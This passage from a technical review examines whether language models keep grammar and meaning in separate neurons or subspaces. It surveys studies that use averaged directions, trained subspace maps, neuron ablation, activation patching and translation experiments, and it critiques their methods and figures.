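Removing the semantic average is much less thorough. Recall was still 0.66 afterward, while guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. One reason may be that the sentence and its paraphrase still share English words, such as *rules* and *must*, which an average of six other languages captures only indirectly. Template accuracy stayed at 0.85, so grammar survives a partial removal of meaning, but this result doesn't show what would happen if all of the meaning were removed.

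### Why the two measures disagree

Removing syntax lowers the similarity between paraphrases on the neighbour measure but raises recall from 0.85 to 0.90. Each figure comes from a single run, but the rise is probably not due to chance, since recall also rose in Gemma3-12b (from 0.55 to 0.64) and slightly in Qwen2-7b (from 0.91 to 0.92).

The rise makes sense because some of the wrong paraphrases in the recall test resemble the original in grammar. Removing the original's syntactic average makes them look less similar to it, so the correct paraphrase moves up the list.

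The score on the neighbour measure may have fallen for a reason that has little to do with meaning. ChatGPT wrote all of the paraphrases, and it may have reworded sentences with the same template in similar ways, giving their paraphrases similar grammar. For example, it turned "We must carefully observe the rules" into a passive, and it might do the same to "We should fairly distribute the tasks." The shared grammar would register as semantic similarity on the neighbour measure, so removing syntax would lower the score even if no meaning was lost. This would not affect the recall test, because it compares each original directly with the paraphrases. Checking whether originals with the same template tend to have paraphrases with the same template would show how much this matters.

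The choice of layer may also contribute to the disagreement. The neighbour scores fell most in the central layers, while the recall figures come from whichever layer gave the best result.

Acevedo and colleagues offer a different explanation for the asymmetry. Removing meaning leaves a sentence's structure intact, but removing syntax may also remove each noun's position relative to the verb, which carries part of the meaning. For example, "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" contain the same words but mean different things.

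This is linguistically plausible, but their results give it little support. If losing such information damaged meaning in general, recall should have fallen. But recall might miss the damage, because the dataset's sentences are mostly about different things, and a search can find the right paraphrase without information about who did what to whom. The loss would also lower the neighbour score only if similarity between sentences reflected these roles. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* that it barely did in four smaller models, even with averaged tokens.

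The overlap between the two averages does not explain the asymmetry either. After Acevedo and colleagues subtracted the overall mean, the cosine similarity between *S* and *T* was only about 0.1. Removing one unit along either vector therefore changes the component along the other by the same small amount, about a tenth of a unit.

The two tests also differed in ways other than the component removed. The syntactic similarity test used concatenated tokens and changed both sentences in each pair, while the semantic similarity test used averaged tokens and changed only the original, not its paraphrase. The random averages are a partial control for this, since they went through the same procedure and did less damage. A fair comparison of the two directions would need the same format and the same treatment of each pair, so for now the asymmetry is better evidence about these tests than about how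 the model organises language.

### How much the averages capture

The share of a sentence's squared length that lies along the syntactic average is

(*X* · *S*)² / (|*S*|² |*X*|²)

and the formula for *T* is the same. To avoid counting the overlap twice, Acevedo and colleagues first removed from *S* the part that lies along *T*. The syntactic share was larger in the first layers and the semantic share in the central ones, but even there the two together accounted for at most about 40%. The rest could include grammar and meaning that a simple average misses, as well as factual knowledge and other information. Squared length is also an imperfect guide to importance, since later layers can depend heavily on a short component.

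They repeated the calculation on Pythia-6.9b, which has saved copies from different stages of its training. Very early in training, the syntactic average accounted for up to about half of the squared length, with a large rise visible at checkpoint 512 of 143,000. The semantic share grew later and gradually. This fits the idea that a model learns word classes and common patterns before it learns what sentences mean.

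However, the semantic average depends on translations, and Pythia does not officially support any of the six languages. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that enough foreign text leaked into its training data to give a signal. If so, some of the delay may reflect the time Pythia took to learn Spanish or Turkish rather than to represent meaning in English.

The sentences in the main experiments had at most ten words. In longer ones, the last three or six tokens would cover only a small part of the structure, and few sentences would share a complete template. Each removal also takes away only one direction per sentence, whereas the subspaces that Saha and colleagues trained can contain many.

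Acevedo and colleagues did not change any hidden states while DeepSeek-V3 was generating text. They expect that the averages could be used to steer a model towards or away from a particular structure or meaning, but leave this to future work. We therefore don't know whether removing the syntactic average would make the model write the grammatical error "The keys to the cabinet is", or whether later layers would work as before.

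## Separate neurons or separate subspaces

Acevedo and colleagues gave every template and sentence its own direction. Saha and colleagues instead looked for a single division of the hidden state that works for all sentences, with some dimensions for syntax, some for semantics and the rest for everything else. They tested how much they had to rearrange a model's hidden states before such a division appeared.

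### Three ways to rearrange a hidden state

They multiply the hidden state *h* by a square matrix *Q* and cut the result into three blocks:

*Qh* = (*u*, *v*, *r*)

Here *u* is the syntactic block, *v* is the semantic block, and *r* is a residual that holds everything else in the hidden state, such as factual knowledge. Without *r*, that information would have to go into *u* or *v*.

The tests differ in which matrices they allow. In the strictest test, *Q* can only reorder the entries, so it succeeds only if grammar and meaning already occupy different neurons. A looser test allows any rotation, so grammar and meaning can share neurons but must lie in perpendicular subspaces. The loosest test allows any invertible linear map (one that can be undone), including those that stretch the space.

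In the two-neuron model, the grammar direction *g* = (1, 0) and the meaning direction *m* = (0.5, 0.87) met at 60 degrees. Mapping (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − 0.58*y*, 1.15*y*) sends *g* to (1, 0) and *m* to (0, 1), which are perpendicular. To remove grammar, we set the first coordinate to zero and then undo the map. One unit of meaning keeps its full reading of 1, whereas ordinary subtraction reduced it to 0.75.

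However, some invertible map can do this for any two directions that don't lie on the same line. If *g* and *m* were one degree apart, the map would have to stretch the space about 115 times more in one direction than in another, which would magnify noise as well as the difference between *g* and *m*. Saha and colleagues therefore limit this ratio. Even so, some of the maps they trained on an image model had ratios of around 10,000, enough to separate two directions that differ by a hundredth of a degree. A later layer would need similarly extreme weights to separate such directions.

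### Training on twins and paraphrases

Saha and colleagues trained *Q* on 3,900 pairs of paraphrases from a Microsoft collection. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a syntax twin for each pair. For example, "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting" is a twin of "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing." The researchers represented each sentence by the average of its tokens' hidden states, usually in the model's second-to-last layer.

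The training loss is contrastive, which means that it compares a matching pair with mismatched ones. For the syntactic block it is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(*u*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ)/τ) ]

where *u*ᵢ is the syntactic block of sentence *i*, *u*ᵢ⁺ is that of its twin, and the *u*ⱼ are those of other sentences. "Sim" is a measure of similarity, and a smaller τ makes the loss more sensitive to differences in it. The loss falls when a sentence moves closer to its twin or further from the others. The semantic block has the same loss with the paraphrase in place of the twin, and training minimises the sum of the two.

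Because the twin has an unrelated meaning, any meaning left in the syntactic block makes the twin look less similar and raises the loss. Training therefore rewards separation directly. Saha and colleagues avoided a serious problem by testing the map on new sentences rather than the ones used in training. Still, the results describe the best separation that training could find, which the model's later layers may not use.

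### What the selectivity scores measure

For the test, Saha and colleagues took 627 sentences from a brain-imaging study, and Gemini wrote 70 paraphrases and 70 twins of each. They then hid one twin among the 70 paraphrases and searched for the candidate closest to the original, once using only the syntactic block and once using only the semantic block. Syntactic selectivity is

(*A*ᵤ − *A*ᵥ) / *A*ᵤ

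where *A*ᵤ is how often the search in the syntactic block finds the twin, and *A*ᵥ is how often the search in the semantic block does. A score of 0 means that the blocks do equally well. A score of 0.94 means that the semantic block finds the twin only 6% as often as the syntactic block. Semantic selectivity reverses the roles, with one paraphrase hidden among 70 twins.

| Model | Map | Syntactic selectivity | Semantic selectivity |
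|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Reordering | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| | Rotation | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| | Any invertible map | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | Reordering | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| | Any invertible map | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Reordering | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| | Any invertible map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The paper's main text attributes the Pythia 410M figures to GPT-2 XL, but the table's caption and the appendix both attribute them to Pythia 410M. The mistake does not affect the argument, because rotation greatly outperforms reordering in all three models.

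Stretching the space improved semantic selectivity in two of the models but not in Pythia 410M. Invertible maps include all rotations, so the slightly lower score there must come from the training rather than the geometry. Saha and colleagues used a single split of the data and reported no error bars. The search method may partly explain the poor scores for reordering. There are too many possible orders to try them all, so they trained a smooth approximation and rounded it to the nearest real reordering, which may have missed a better one.

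A more basic limitation is that the scores are ratios, so they don't show how often either search succeeds. Success rates of 90% and 6% give the same selectivity as 15% and 1%. This may be why selectivity stayed high at every layer of GPT-2 XL, even though Acevedo and colleagues found little semantic similarity in the early layers of DeepSeek-V3.

The choice of candidates can also hide overlap. Suppose the syntactic block contains mostly grammar but also a good deal of meaning. In a search for one paraphrase among 70 twins, every twin may still be closer than the paraphrase, so the paraphrase never comes first and the block appears to contain no meaning. Searching for the paraphrase among unrelated sentences would better test how much meaning the block contains.

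Finally, shared words could explain part of the result. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share many words, which makes the semantic scores less surprising. They find the syntactic scores more striking because twins rarely have the same token in the same position. But they averaged the hidden states over all tokens, so a shared word can make two sentences similar wherever it occurs. For example, the sentences about whales and dolphins share *through*, *their* and *when*. The semantic block might therefore rely partly on content words and the syntactic block partly on function words.

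### Removing subspaces in smaller networks

Saha and colleagues looked for double dissociations only in recurrent networks with 256 units. Some of these networks received noisy signals about motion and colour, along with a cue indicating which one to report. Intact networks were right 87% of the time on both tasks. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion to 51%, roughly chance, but left colour at 84%. Removing the colour subspace lowered colour to 56% and left motion at 85%. Only the invertible maps, not reordering or rotation, produced this double dissociation.

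The same networks show why a retrieval test cannot replace ablation. Saha and colleagues also used regression to find one direction that predicted the motion signal and another that predicted colour. Each accounted for about three quarters of the variation in its signal, and the two were almost perpendicular. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The syntactic and semantic blocks of a language model could likewise be easy to read but unnecessary for what it writes. Saha and colleagues consider behavioural tests a natural next step.

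Control experiments address the objection that a flexible enough map can split anything. The double dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops. The learned maps scored 0.26 on the motion and colour tasks, while random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The method also failed to separate pairs of tasks that share a computation, as it should. In an image model, training on random labels gave selectivity close to chance.

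These controls make it unlikely that the method finds separation where none exists. But none of them used a language model, and shuffling the labels would not show whether the syntactic block contains grammar or just the function words that a sentence shares with its twin. Shuffling breaks the link between the two sentences, which removes shared grammar and shared words together, so the score would collapse in either case.

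### Neurons that matter for grammar

Some neurons may matter much more for grammar than others, even if grammar and meaning don't occupy separate sets of neurons. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) searched for such neurons in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, they compared hidden states at the last token of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and selected the 1% of units that differed most. When they did this separately on two halves of the sentences, 63 to 95% of the selected units were the same, compared with 1% expected by chance.

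Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma. It was less specific to these units under other settings. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced the units with an average activation instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.9 points, compared with 5.8 for random units. When they removed 5% of units instead of 1%, it fell by 15.2 points, compared with 12.7 for random units.

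The study found no general grammar neurons, since no unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. Agreement came closest to being a category of its own. Subject-verb, determiner-noun and pronoun-antecedent agreement shared 15 to 23% of their units with each other, but only 6 to 8% with other phenomena.

To check whether the agreement units also respond to meaning, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which kept the sentence grammatical but changed its meaning. Of the agreement units, 13% were also among the units that responded most to these swaps. They conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, because this overlap is somewhat lower than the overlap between types of agreement. But the agreement units overlap even less with the units for other grammatical rules, which is hard to reconcile with a boundary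 between grammar and meaning.

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested for a double dissociation in language models. They studied MLP neurons, each of which computes a number and passes it through a nonlinear function. In most current models, this function lets negative numbers have a small effect. They selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose numbers deviated most from a bell curve and set those neurons' negative numbers to zero. Accuracy on sentence pairs that test grammar fell sharply in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and less in Qwen3 8B.

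For comparison, they did the same to the 40% of Llama's neurons that were closest to a bell curve, which made the model about as bad at predicting ordinary text as changing the 1% did. This left its grammar largely intact, but raised its error rate on eight tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for changing the 1%.

This is good evidence that some neurons matter more for grammar than for other abilities. It less clearly separates grammar from meaning, because answering science questions takes much more than understanding sentences. TruthfulQA, one of the eight tests, showed the opposite pattern, with errors rising by 5 points after the change to the 1% and by 2 points after the change to the 40%. Within ordinary text, the 1% mattered most for predicting determiners, auxiliaries, punctuation and similar items, so these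 neurons may handle function words more than the relations between phrases.

The finding is compatible with the failure of reordering in Saha and colleagues' experiments, because they reordered the entries of the hidden state, whereas Kong and colleagues changed neurons inside the MLPs. Results from the recurrent networks suggest that the choice of nonlinear function matters. On two unrelated tasks, networks whose units could only be positive had specialised units, and removing them gave a double dissociation score of 0.59. In networks whose units could also be negative, the score was 0 for single units and 0.47 for subspaces.

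Other evidence for grammar neurons is weaker. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) found that disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons changed the word class of the predicted next word 41% of the time, compared with 4% for random neurons. But a word from a different class can still be grammatical, as both *on* and *missing* are after "The keys are".

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that a probe could distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using only about ten selected neurons. Probes that used random sets of the same size also did fairly well, so a probe can detect grammaticality from a small set of neurons even if they aren't specialised for grammar.

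### Comparison with the human brain

Brain imaging has produced a result similar to the one from reordering. In *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings*, Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues (2020) scanned 49 people in three experiments. In one, participants read sentences in which a verb either made no sense or had the wrong grammatical form. No language area responded reliably more to syntax than to word meaning in any experiment, and several responded more to word meaning. In *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, Shain, Kean and colleagues (2024) tested 75 people and also found that areas across the language network were sensitive to both.

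Fedorenko and colleagues note that their scanner could have missed selectivity in individual cells or small circuits. A brain without a syntax area could still represent syntax and meaning in separate subspaces, as could a model without separate neurons for them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroscience of Syntax*, damage to any part of the language network causes similar difficulties in understanding syntax, so the evidence from brain damage is less clear-cut than the textbook contrast between Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia suggests.

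Saha and colleagues used their two blocks to predict brain activity in people reading the 627 test sentences. The semantic block predicted activity in the language areas better than the syntactic block did, and the original hidden states, which contain both, did best. They take this as consistent with a language network that is more sensitive to meaning than to form. However, some of the semantic block's advantage may come from vocabulary. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* also found that these areas respond fully only when people can work out a sentence's structure.

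## Changing grammar inside the model and watching the output

The probes, averages and trained subspaces described so far show what information researchers can read from a hidden state. To test which of that information the model uses, researchers edit the hidden state partway through the computation and let the remaining layers run.

### Patching a plural into a singular sentence

The standard edit, activation patching, needs two inputs. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) pairs "The author near the senators", which should continue with *is*, with "The authors near the senators", which should continue with *are*. An experimenter runs the plural sentence and saves its hidden states, then runs the singular sentence up to, say, layer 5 and replaces the hidden state at *author* with the one saved at *authors*. The remaining layers run as usual, and the experimenter checks whether *are*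 has become more likely.

If the answer changes, the state at the noun after layer 5 carried information that later layers use to choose the verb. Repeating the patch at every layer and position shows the route this information takes. Patching the noun should change the answer in early layers but not in late ones, because by then attention heads have already carried the noun's number to *senators*, the last token, where the model predicts the verb. From then on, only a patch at *senators* can change the answer.

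Copying a whole hidden state is a blunt edit. If the plural sentence were "The farmers near the senators", the patch would also replace the author with farmers. To change the number alone, researchers swap only the reading along one direction *a* of length 1:

*b*′ = *b* + (*s* · *a* − *b* · *a*) *a*

Here *b* is the hidden state in the sentence being edited (the base), and *s* is the hidden state in the sentence that supplies the new value (the source). If the singular noun in the base has the value −2 along *a* and the plural noun in the source has the value 3, the edit adds 5*a*. Everything perpendicular to *a* stays the same.

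Arora and colleagues measure the effect with a log odds-ratio:

log [ (*p*(is) / *p*(are)) × (*p*′(are) / *p*′(is)) ]

where *p* is a probability before the edit and *p*′ is the probability after it. If *is* starts out six times as likely as *are* and ends up one sixth as likely, the score is log 36, or about 3.6. An edit with no effect scores 0. The score covers only two words, so it would not register an edit that also damaged the information about authors.

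### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In counterfactual editing, which needs no second sentence, researchers calculate what a hidden state would look like if one property were different. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) did this to BERT in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, using a method they called AlterRep. In one test, BERT has to fill the blank in "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The correct verb is *is*, because the blank lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". If BERT treated the blank as part of that clause, the verb should agree with *officers*.

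They first trained a linear classifier to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another classifier on what was left, and continued until they had eight perpendicular directions. All the verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, which looks the same in the singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to encode number.

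To make BERT treat the blank as inside the clause, they flipped the sign of every component that pointed towards "outside" and multiplied all eight components by 4:

*h*⁺ = *h*ₙ + 4 Σ |*w* · *h*| *w*

where the sum runs over the eight directions *w*, each of length 1, and *h*ₙ is the part of the hidden state perpendicular to all of them. Readings of −0.5 and 0.2 would become 2 and 0.8, for example.

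As predicted, BERT became more likely to choose the wrong verb. Editing layer 7 of 12 raised the probability of error, originally about 8%, by up to 14 percentage points. BERT still favoured the right verb on average, even though the edit had exaggerated the components fourfold. The opposite edit, which pushed the blank further outside the clause, lowered the error by at most 2 points, but the error was already low. In sentences that BERT had got wrong, the same edit lowered the error by up to 16 points.

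Probes could read the clause boundary from every layer, but editing it had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8. The edit did not noticeably change the error when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Editing random subspaces did not produce the predicted pattern.

Ravfogel and colleagues studied five types of relative clause, such as "that the employee welcomed" and "welcomed by the employee". Directions learned from one type also changed agreement in sentences with the other types, but the effect was smaller. BERT therefore seems to have a partly general representation of being inside a relative clause, along with some information specific to each type.

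This representation may encode meaning as well as grammar. The boundary that determines whether *is* or *are* is correct also determines who is happy, the skater or the officers. Ravfogel and colleagues measured only the effect on the verb, so we don't know whether their edit also changed BERT's interpretation of the sentence.

### When the edit misses a copy

An edit that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that a model may store the same syntactic information twice. Suppose a hidden state with two entries is (1, 1) for plural nouns and (−1, −1) for singular ones. A probe that uses only the second entry is perfectly accurate. If researchers edit a singular state until this probe predicts "plural", they get (−1, 1). But if the next layer uses only the first entry,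 which still encodes "singular", the output doesn't change. The researchers would wrongly conclude that the model ignores grammatical number.

BERT seems to store syntax redundantly. Tucker and colleagues estimated how much information its hidden states contain about each word's depth in the syntax tree. The first half of each hidden state's entries contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the second half 2.6, and all the entries together only 2.7.

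They solved this by hiding a random subset of the entries from the probe at each training step, a technique called dropout. In the example above, the probe can no longer depend on the second entry alone, so it learns to use both. An edit based on the probe then changes both copies.

Tucker and colleagues tested this on ambiguous sentences like "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall." If the man saw only the girl, "the dog" starts a new clause and the verb should be *was*. If "the girl and the dog" is a single phrase, the verb should be *were*. They adjusted BERT's hidden states until a probe detected one structure or the other, then checked which verb became more likely. Adjustments based on ordinary probes for word depth had little or no effect, but those based on probes trained with 40% dropout moved the predictions much further, and toward the verb that fit the structure.

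The difference mattered more for a version of BERT trained to answer questions. Earlier work had found no evidence that this model used syntax. With dropout probes, changing the structure of "I saw the men and the women were tall" changed its answer to "Who was tall?" Supplying the correct structure also improved its answers to other difficult questions. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at recovering syntax trees, so better probe accuracy can't explain the stronger effects.

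In two versions of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, even the new probes never changed predictions by more than 1 percentage point. For every ambiguous prompt, both models predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, so they may not have used the prompts' structure at all.

Redundancy may also explain why, in Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks, removing a direction that predicted motion well barely affected performance on the motion task. The network could have been using another direction that also encoded motion. An edit with little effect is weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information removed, unless the researchers have also looked for other copies of it.

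### Directions trained to change the output

Researchers can avoid choosing the wrong copy by training the direction on the model's output instead of on labels. This method, distributed alignment search, starts with a random direction *a*, swaps the readings of two sentences along it, and adjusts *a* until the model predicts the word that fits the source sentence. The model's weights stay fixed.

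Arora and colleagues compared this method with six others on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, the average log odds-ratio was 9.95 for the trained directions, 3.42 for directions from linear probes and 2.91 for the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. Random directions scored 0.01.

However, the trained directions have an unfair advantage. Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with the correct words replaced by *dog* and *give*, which are unrelated to the sentences' grammar. The method still found directions that switched the model between these two words. With the scores on this control subtracted, the trained directions scored 2.48, below the probes' 3.79 and the class averages' 2.85. The method even found an effect in an untrained model.

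A trained direction can force a grammatical output without corresponding to anything grammatical in the model. Researchers can test for this by applying the direction to sentences with different words or a different construction. A shortcut that only produces *are* in the training sentences should fail on the new sentences, while a direction for an abstract property such as "plural subject" should still work.

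*CausalGym* also includes a case in which grammar and meaning are hard to tell apart. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with *any*, but if *the* replaces *no*, it needs *some*. In Pythia 1B, the word where editing was effective shifted from *no* to *that* in the early layers, then to *has* in the middle layers and *landed* in the later ones. The word *no* both permits *any* and makes the sentence negative. The experiment scored only the choice between *any* and *some*, so the edited direction could represent the grammatical rule permitting *any*, the negation, or both.

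### Do questions and relative clauses share a mechanism?

In "I know who the man liked", the object of *liked* is missing from its usual place because *who* stands for it earlier. Linguists call *who* the filler and the empty place the gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it needs an object such as *him*. Most theories of syntax treat the many constructions that contain a filler and a gap as related.

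Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether Pythia models treat seven filler-gap constructions alike, including questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked." They trained a direction in the model's activations on six constructions and applied it to the seventh. If the direction transferred, swapping activation values along it between sentences should make the model expect a gap where it had expected an object.

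The experiment had two controls. One was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but has no gap. The other had the same possible outputs as the main task, a full stop or *him*, but the choice depended on whether the verb takes an object, as *liked* does and *ran* does not. A direction that only made full stops more likely would work as well on this control as on the main task.

In sentences with one clause, transfer to the construction left out of training was significantly stronger than to either control at every position. This is good evidence that the model shares part of its processing across constructions. But the mechanism is less abstract than a linguist's rule. Transfer was weaker for relative clauses and for questions inside another sentence, such as "I wonder who the man liked." It was also stronger when the fillers were of the same kind, both people (*who*) or both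 things (*what*). The rule for gaps doesn't depend on whether the filler is a person or a thing, so the direction seems to carry some information about the filler's meaning or the word itself.

Directions transferred poorly between sentences with one clause and those with an extra clause between filler and gap, such as "I know who the woman said the man liked." This is stronger evidence against an abstract rule, since these constructions interest linguists partly because they can cross clauses. A direction that doesn't transfer across this difference may capture only a local version of the pattern.

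In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extended the test to fifteen languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They learned a direction from English pairs like "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", then applied it to Italian or Bulgarian sentences. They did the same for gaps and for the gender of pronouns. In all three cases, the directions transferred significantly better to other languages than to unrelated constructions or arbitrary output words.

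Their sentences had matching vocabulary across languages, so a direction might have linked translated words, such as *are* and *sono*, instead of representing number. To check, they kept the same sentences but tested other output words that required the same grammatical choice. The directions for number and gaps still worked, which makes a simple link between translations unlikely. They had no equivalent test for pronoun gender.

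Transfer was strongest between languages with similar grammar. The researchers regard this as further evidence for syntactic mechanisms, but it is less convincing than the test with new words. Languages with similar grammar often have similar vocabulary, as Spanish and Portuguese do, which could also help a direction transfer.

### Following a plural noun to its verb

These studies show that changing a direction affects the output, but not how the information gets from the noun to the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced how it does so in Pythia-70M, a very small six-layer model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

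In a prompt like "The dogs that the woman sees", which should continue with a plural verb, *dogs* has a plural feature from the start. An attention head then copies information about number to the last token, where it activates a feature that makes plural verbs more likely. A second route passes through *that* first. To test each link, Solinsky and Pakhomov replaced the value of a feature with its value in "The dog that the woman sees" and measured what changed further along. They scored the final effect on 367 pairs of verb forms, so the result doesn't depend on *is* and *are* alone.

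Nearly all the important noun features marked the plural. The model seems to produce the singular by default, unless a plural feature suppresses it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that plural features also predominated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, replacing the main plural feature in a plural sentence moved the choice of verb 56% of the way to the singular, while the reverse edit moved it only 26% of the way to the plural. In Llama, the edit toward the plural had the larger effect, at 69% compared with 46% toward the singular, so a singular default fits Llama less well.

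The noun features worked across constructions, but the routes that carry number to the verb did not. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb agrees with *mother*, the word just before it, so no attention head has to carry the number from another word. Pythia used partly different features in this case. The route through *that* also interfered, because it copied the plural of *boys* to every later word in the clause. Removing this copy at *mother* increased the model's preference for the correct singular verb.

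When Solinsky and Pakhomov switched on another feature at the end of prompts like "The dogs that the woman sees", it strongly promoted plural verbs. But without this edit, the feature did not respond to whether *dogs* was singular or plural. The edit had activated a feature that could produce the right verb form but that the model does not use in these sentences. Studies that only change a state and observe the output can't distinguish such a feature from one the model does use.

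The plural features in Pythia also carry some meaning. One was most active on words for people and groups, such as *women*, *farmers* and *companies*. Another was most active on words for objects, such as *lamps* and *buckets*, and a third on words connected with art, learning or religion, such as *poems* and *monks*. Removing one of these features changed the verb, but it might also have removed information about what kind of thing the noun refers to, which the researchers did not test.

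The autoencoders may have split a single plural direction into several pieces, as Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect they did with some other features. The larger models had fewer features for grammatical number, and in each of them one such feature dominated in all three constructions tested. The mixture of number and meaning may therefore result partly from the method or from Pythia's small size.

### Separating language from content in translation

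Agreement experiments change grammar and measure a grammatical result, while translation experiments can track several properties of the same output. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B translate single words, with a few examples in each prompt. In one prompt, the model had to translate the German word for *book* into Italian, and in another, the French word for *lemon* into Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the last token from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

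With a patch at any of the first 12 layers, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. From layer 12, the patch changed only the language, and the model wrote *limone*, Italian for lemon. From about layer 16, the patch also changed the content, and the model wrote *libro*, Italian for book.

After an early patch, later layers can still collect the original language and content from the rest of the prompt, so a patch lasts only if it comes after the layers that collect this information. "Layer 12" is therefore the layer by which the output language has reached the last token, though the model may have computed it earlier at another position.

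The order alone doesn't prove that language and content are independent, because the model could still represent "book in German" and "book in French" as separate concepts. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the same concept across several languages and patched in the average. Translation improved, whereas averaging language-specific concepts should have produced a confusing mixture. They reported similar results in six other models. They also noted that a parallel study of factual recall had found the opposite order, with content before language, so the order may depend on the task.

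### Word order as a third component

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) adds word order to this design. In French, the adjective in "the green car" follows the noun (*la voiture verte*), while Dutch puts the adjective first, as in *de rode stoel* ("the red chair"). The base prompt asks the model to translate "I saw the green car" into French and ends with "J'ai vu la". The other prompt, called the plant, asks for a Dutch translation of "I saw the red chair" and ends with "Ik zag de". Each prompt also includes one complete example translation.

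The next word can independently match either prompt in language, content and word order, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes, each corresponding to a different word.

| Next word | Language | Content | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *voiture* (car) | French | green car | noun first |
| *verte* (green) | French | green car | adjective first |
| *chaise* (chair) | French | red chair | noun first |
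| *rouge* (red) | French | red chair | adjective first |
| *auto* (car) | Dutch | green car | noun first |
| *groene* (green) | Dutch | green car | adjective first |
| *stoel* (chair) | Dutch | red chair | noun first |
| *rode* (red) | Dutch | red chair | adjective first |

Without a patch, the model should write *voiture*. The researchers copied hidden states from the Dutch prompt into the French one, one layer at a time, and recorded the probability of all eight words. In Llama 3 8B, patching the early layers changed nothing. Patching later layers changed word order first, then language, then content. From layer 14 the most likely word was *verte*, which is still French and still describes the green car, but follows Dutch word order. From layer 17 it was *groene*, Dutch for "green", and from layer 19 it was *rode*, Dutch for "red".

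The researchers got similar results with the logit lens, which converts the hidden states at intermediate layers directly into word predictions. When Llama 3 translated the German for "I saw the red apple" into French, the intermediate layers favoured the English word *apple* over *red*. The prediction already followed French word order while it was still in English. The smallest model, mGPT, had no such English stage.

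The full experiment covered three models and three constructions: noun phrases, the order of verb and object, and the order of a modal verb and its infinitive, as in "has to sleep". The table shows the largest rise in the probability of a word that matches the plant in word order alone, in word order and language, and in all three respects. The figures are averages over all the language pairs, with the layer where each rise occurred in brackets.

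| Construction | Model | Word order only | Word order and language | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | mGPT | 0.02 (7) | 0.12 (12) | 0.23 (19) |
| | Aya Expanse 8B | 0.10 (11) | 0.52 (19) | 0.65 (31) |
| | Llama 3 8B | 0.09 (14) | 0.21 (16) | 0.55 (25) |
| Verb and object | mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.04 (12) | 0.09 (19) |
| | Aya Expanse 8B | 0.07 (15) | 0.27 (16) | 0.41 (29) |
| | Llama 3 8B | 0.08 (14) | 0.11 (14) | 0.31 (27) |
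| Modal verb | mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.07 (12) | 0.35 (23) |
| | Aya Expanse 8B | 0.06 (18) | 0.37 (19) | 0.63 (29) |
| | Llama 3 8B | 0.05 (15) | 0.19 (16) | 0.57 (31) |

In eight of the nine combinations, word order changed at the earliest layer, followed by language and then content. The exception is Llama 3 on verbs and objects, where word order and language changed at the same layer. But three of the eight come from mGPT, where the effect of word order alone was between 0.00 and 0.02. Some layer must have the largest value even when all the values are negligible, so these three provide almost no evidence for the order. The evidence comes from the other two models, where five of six combinations fit, often with only one or two layers between word order and language.

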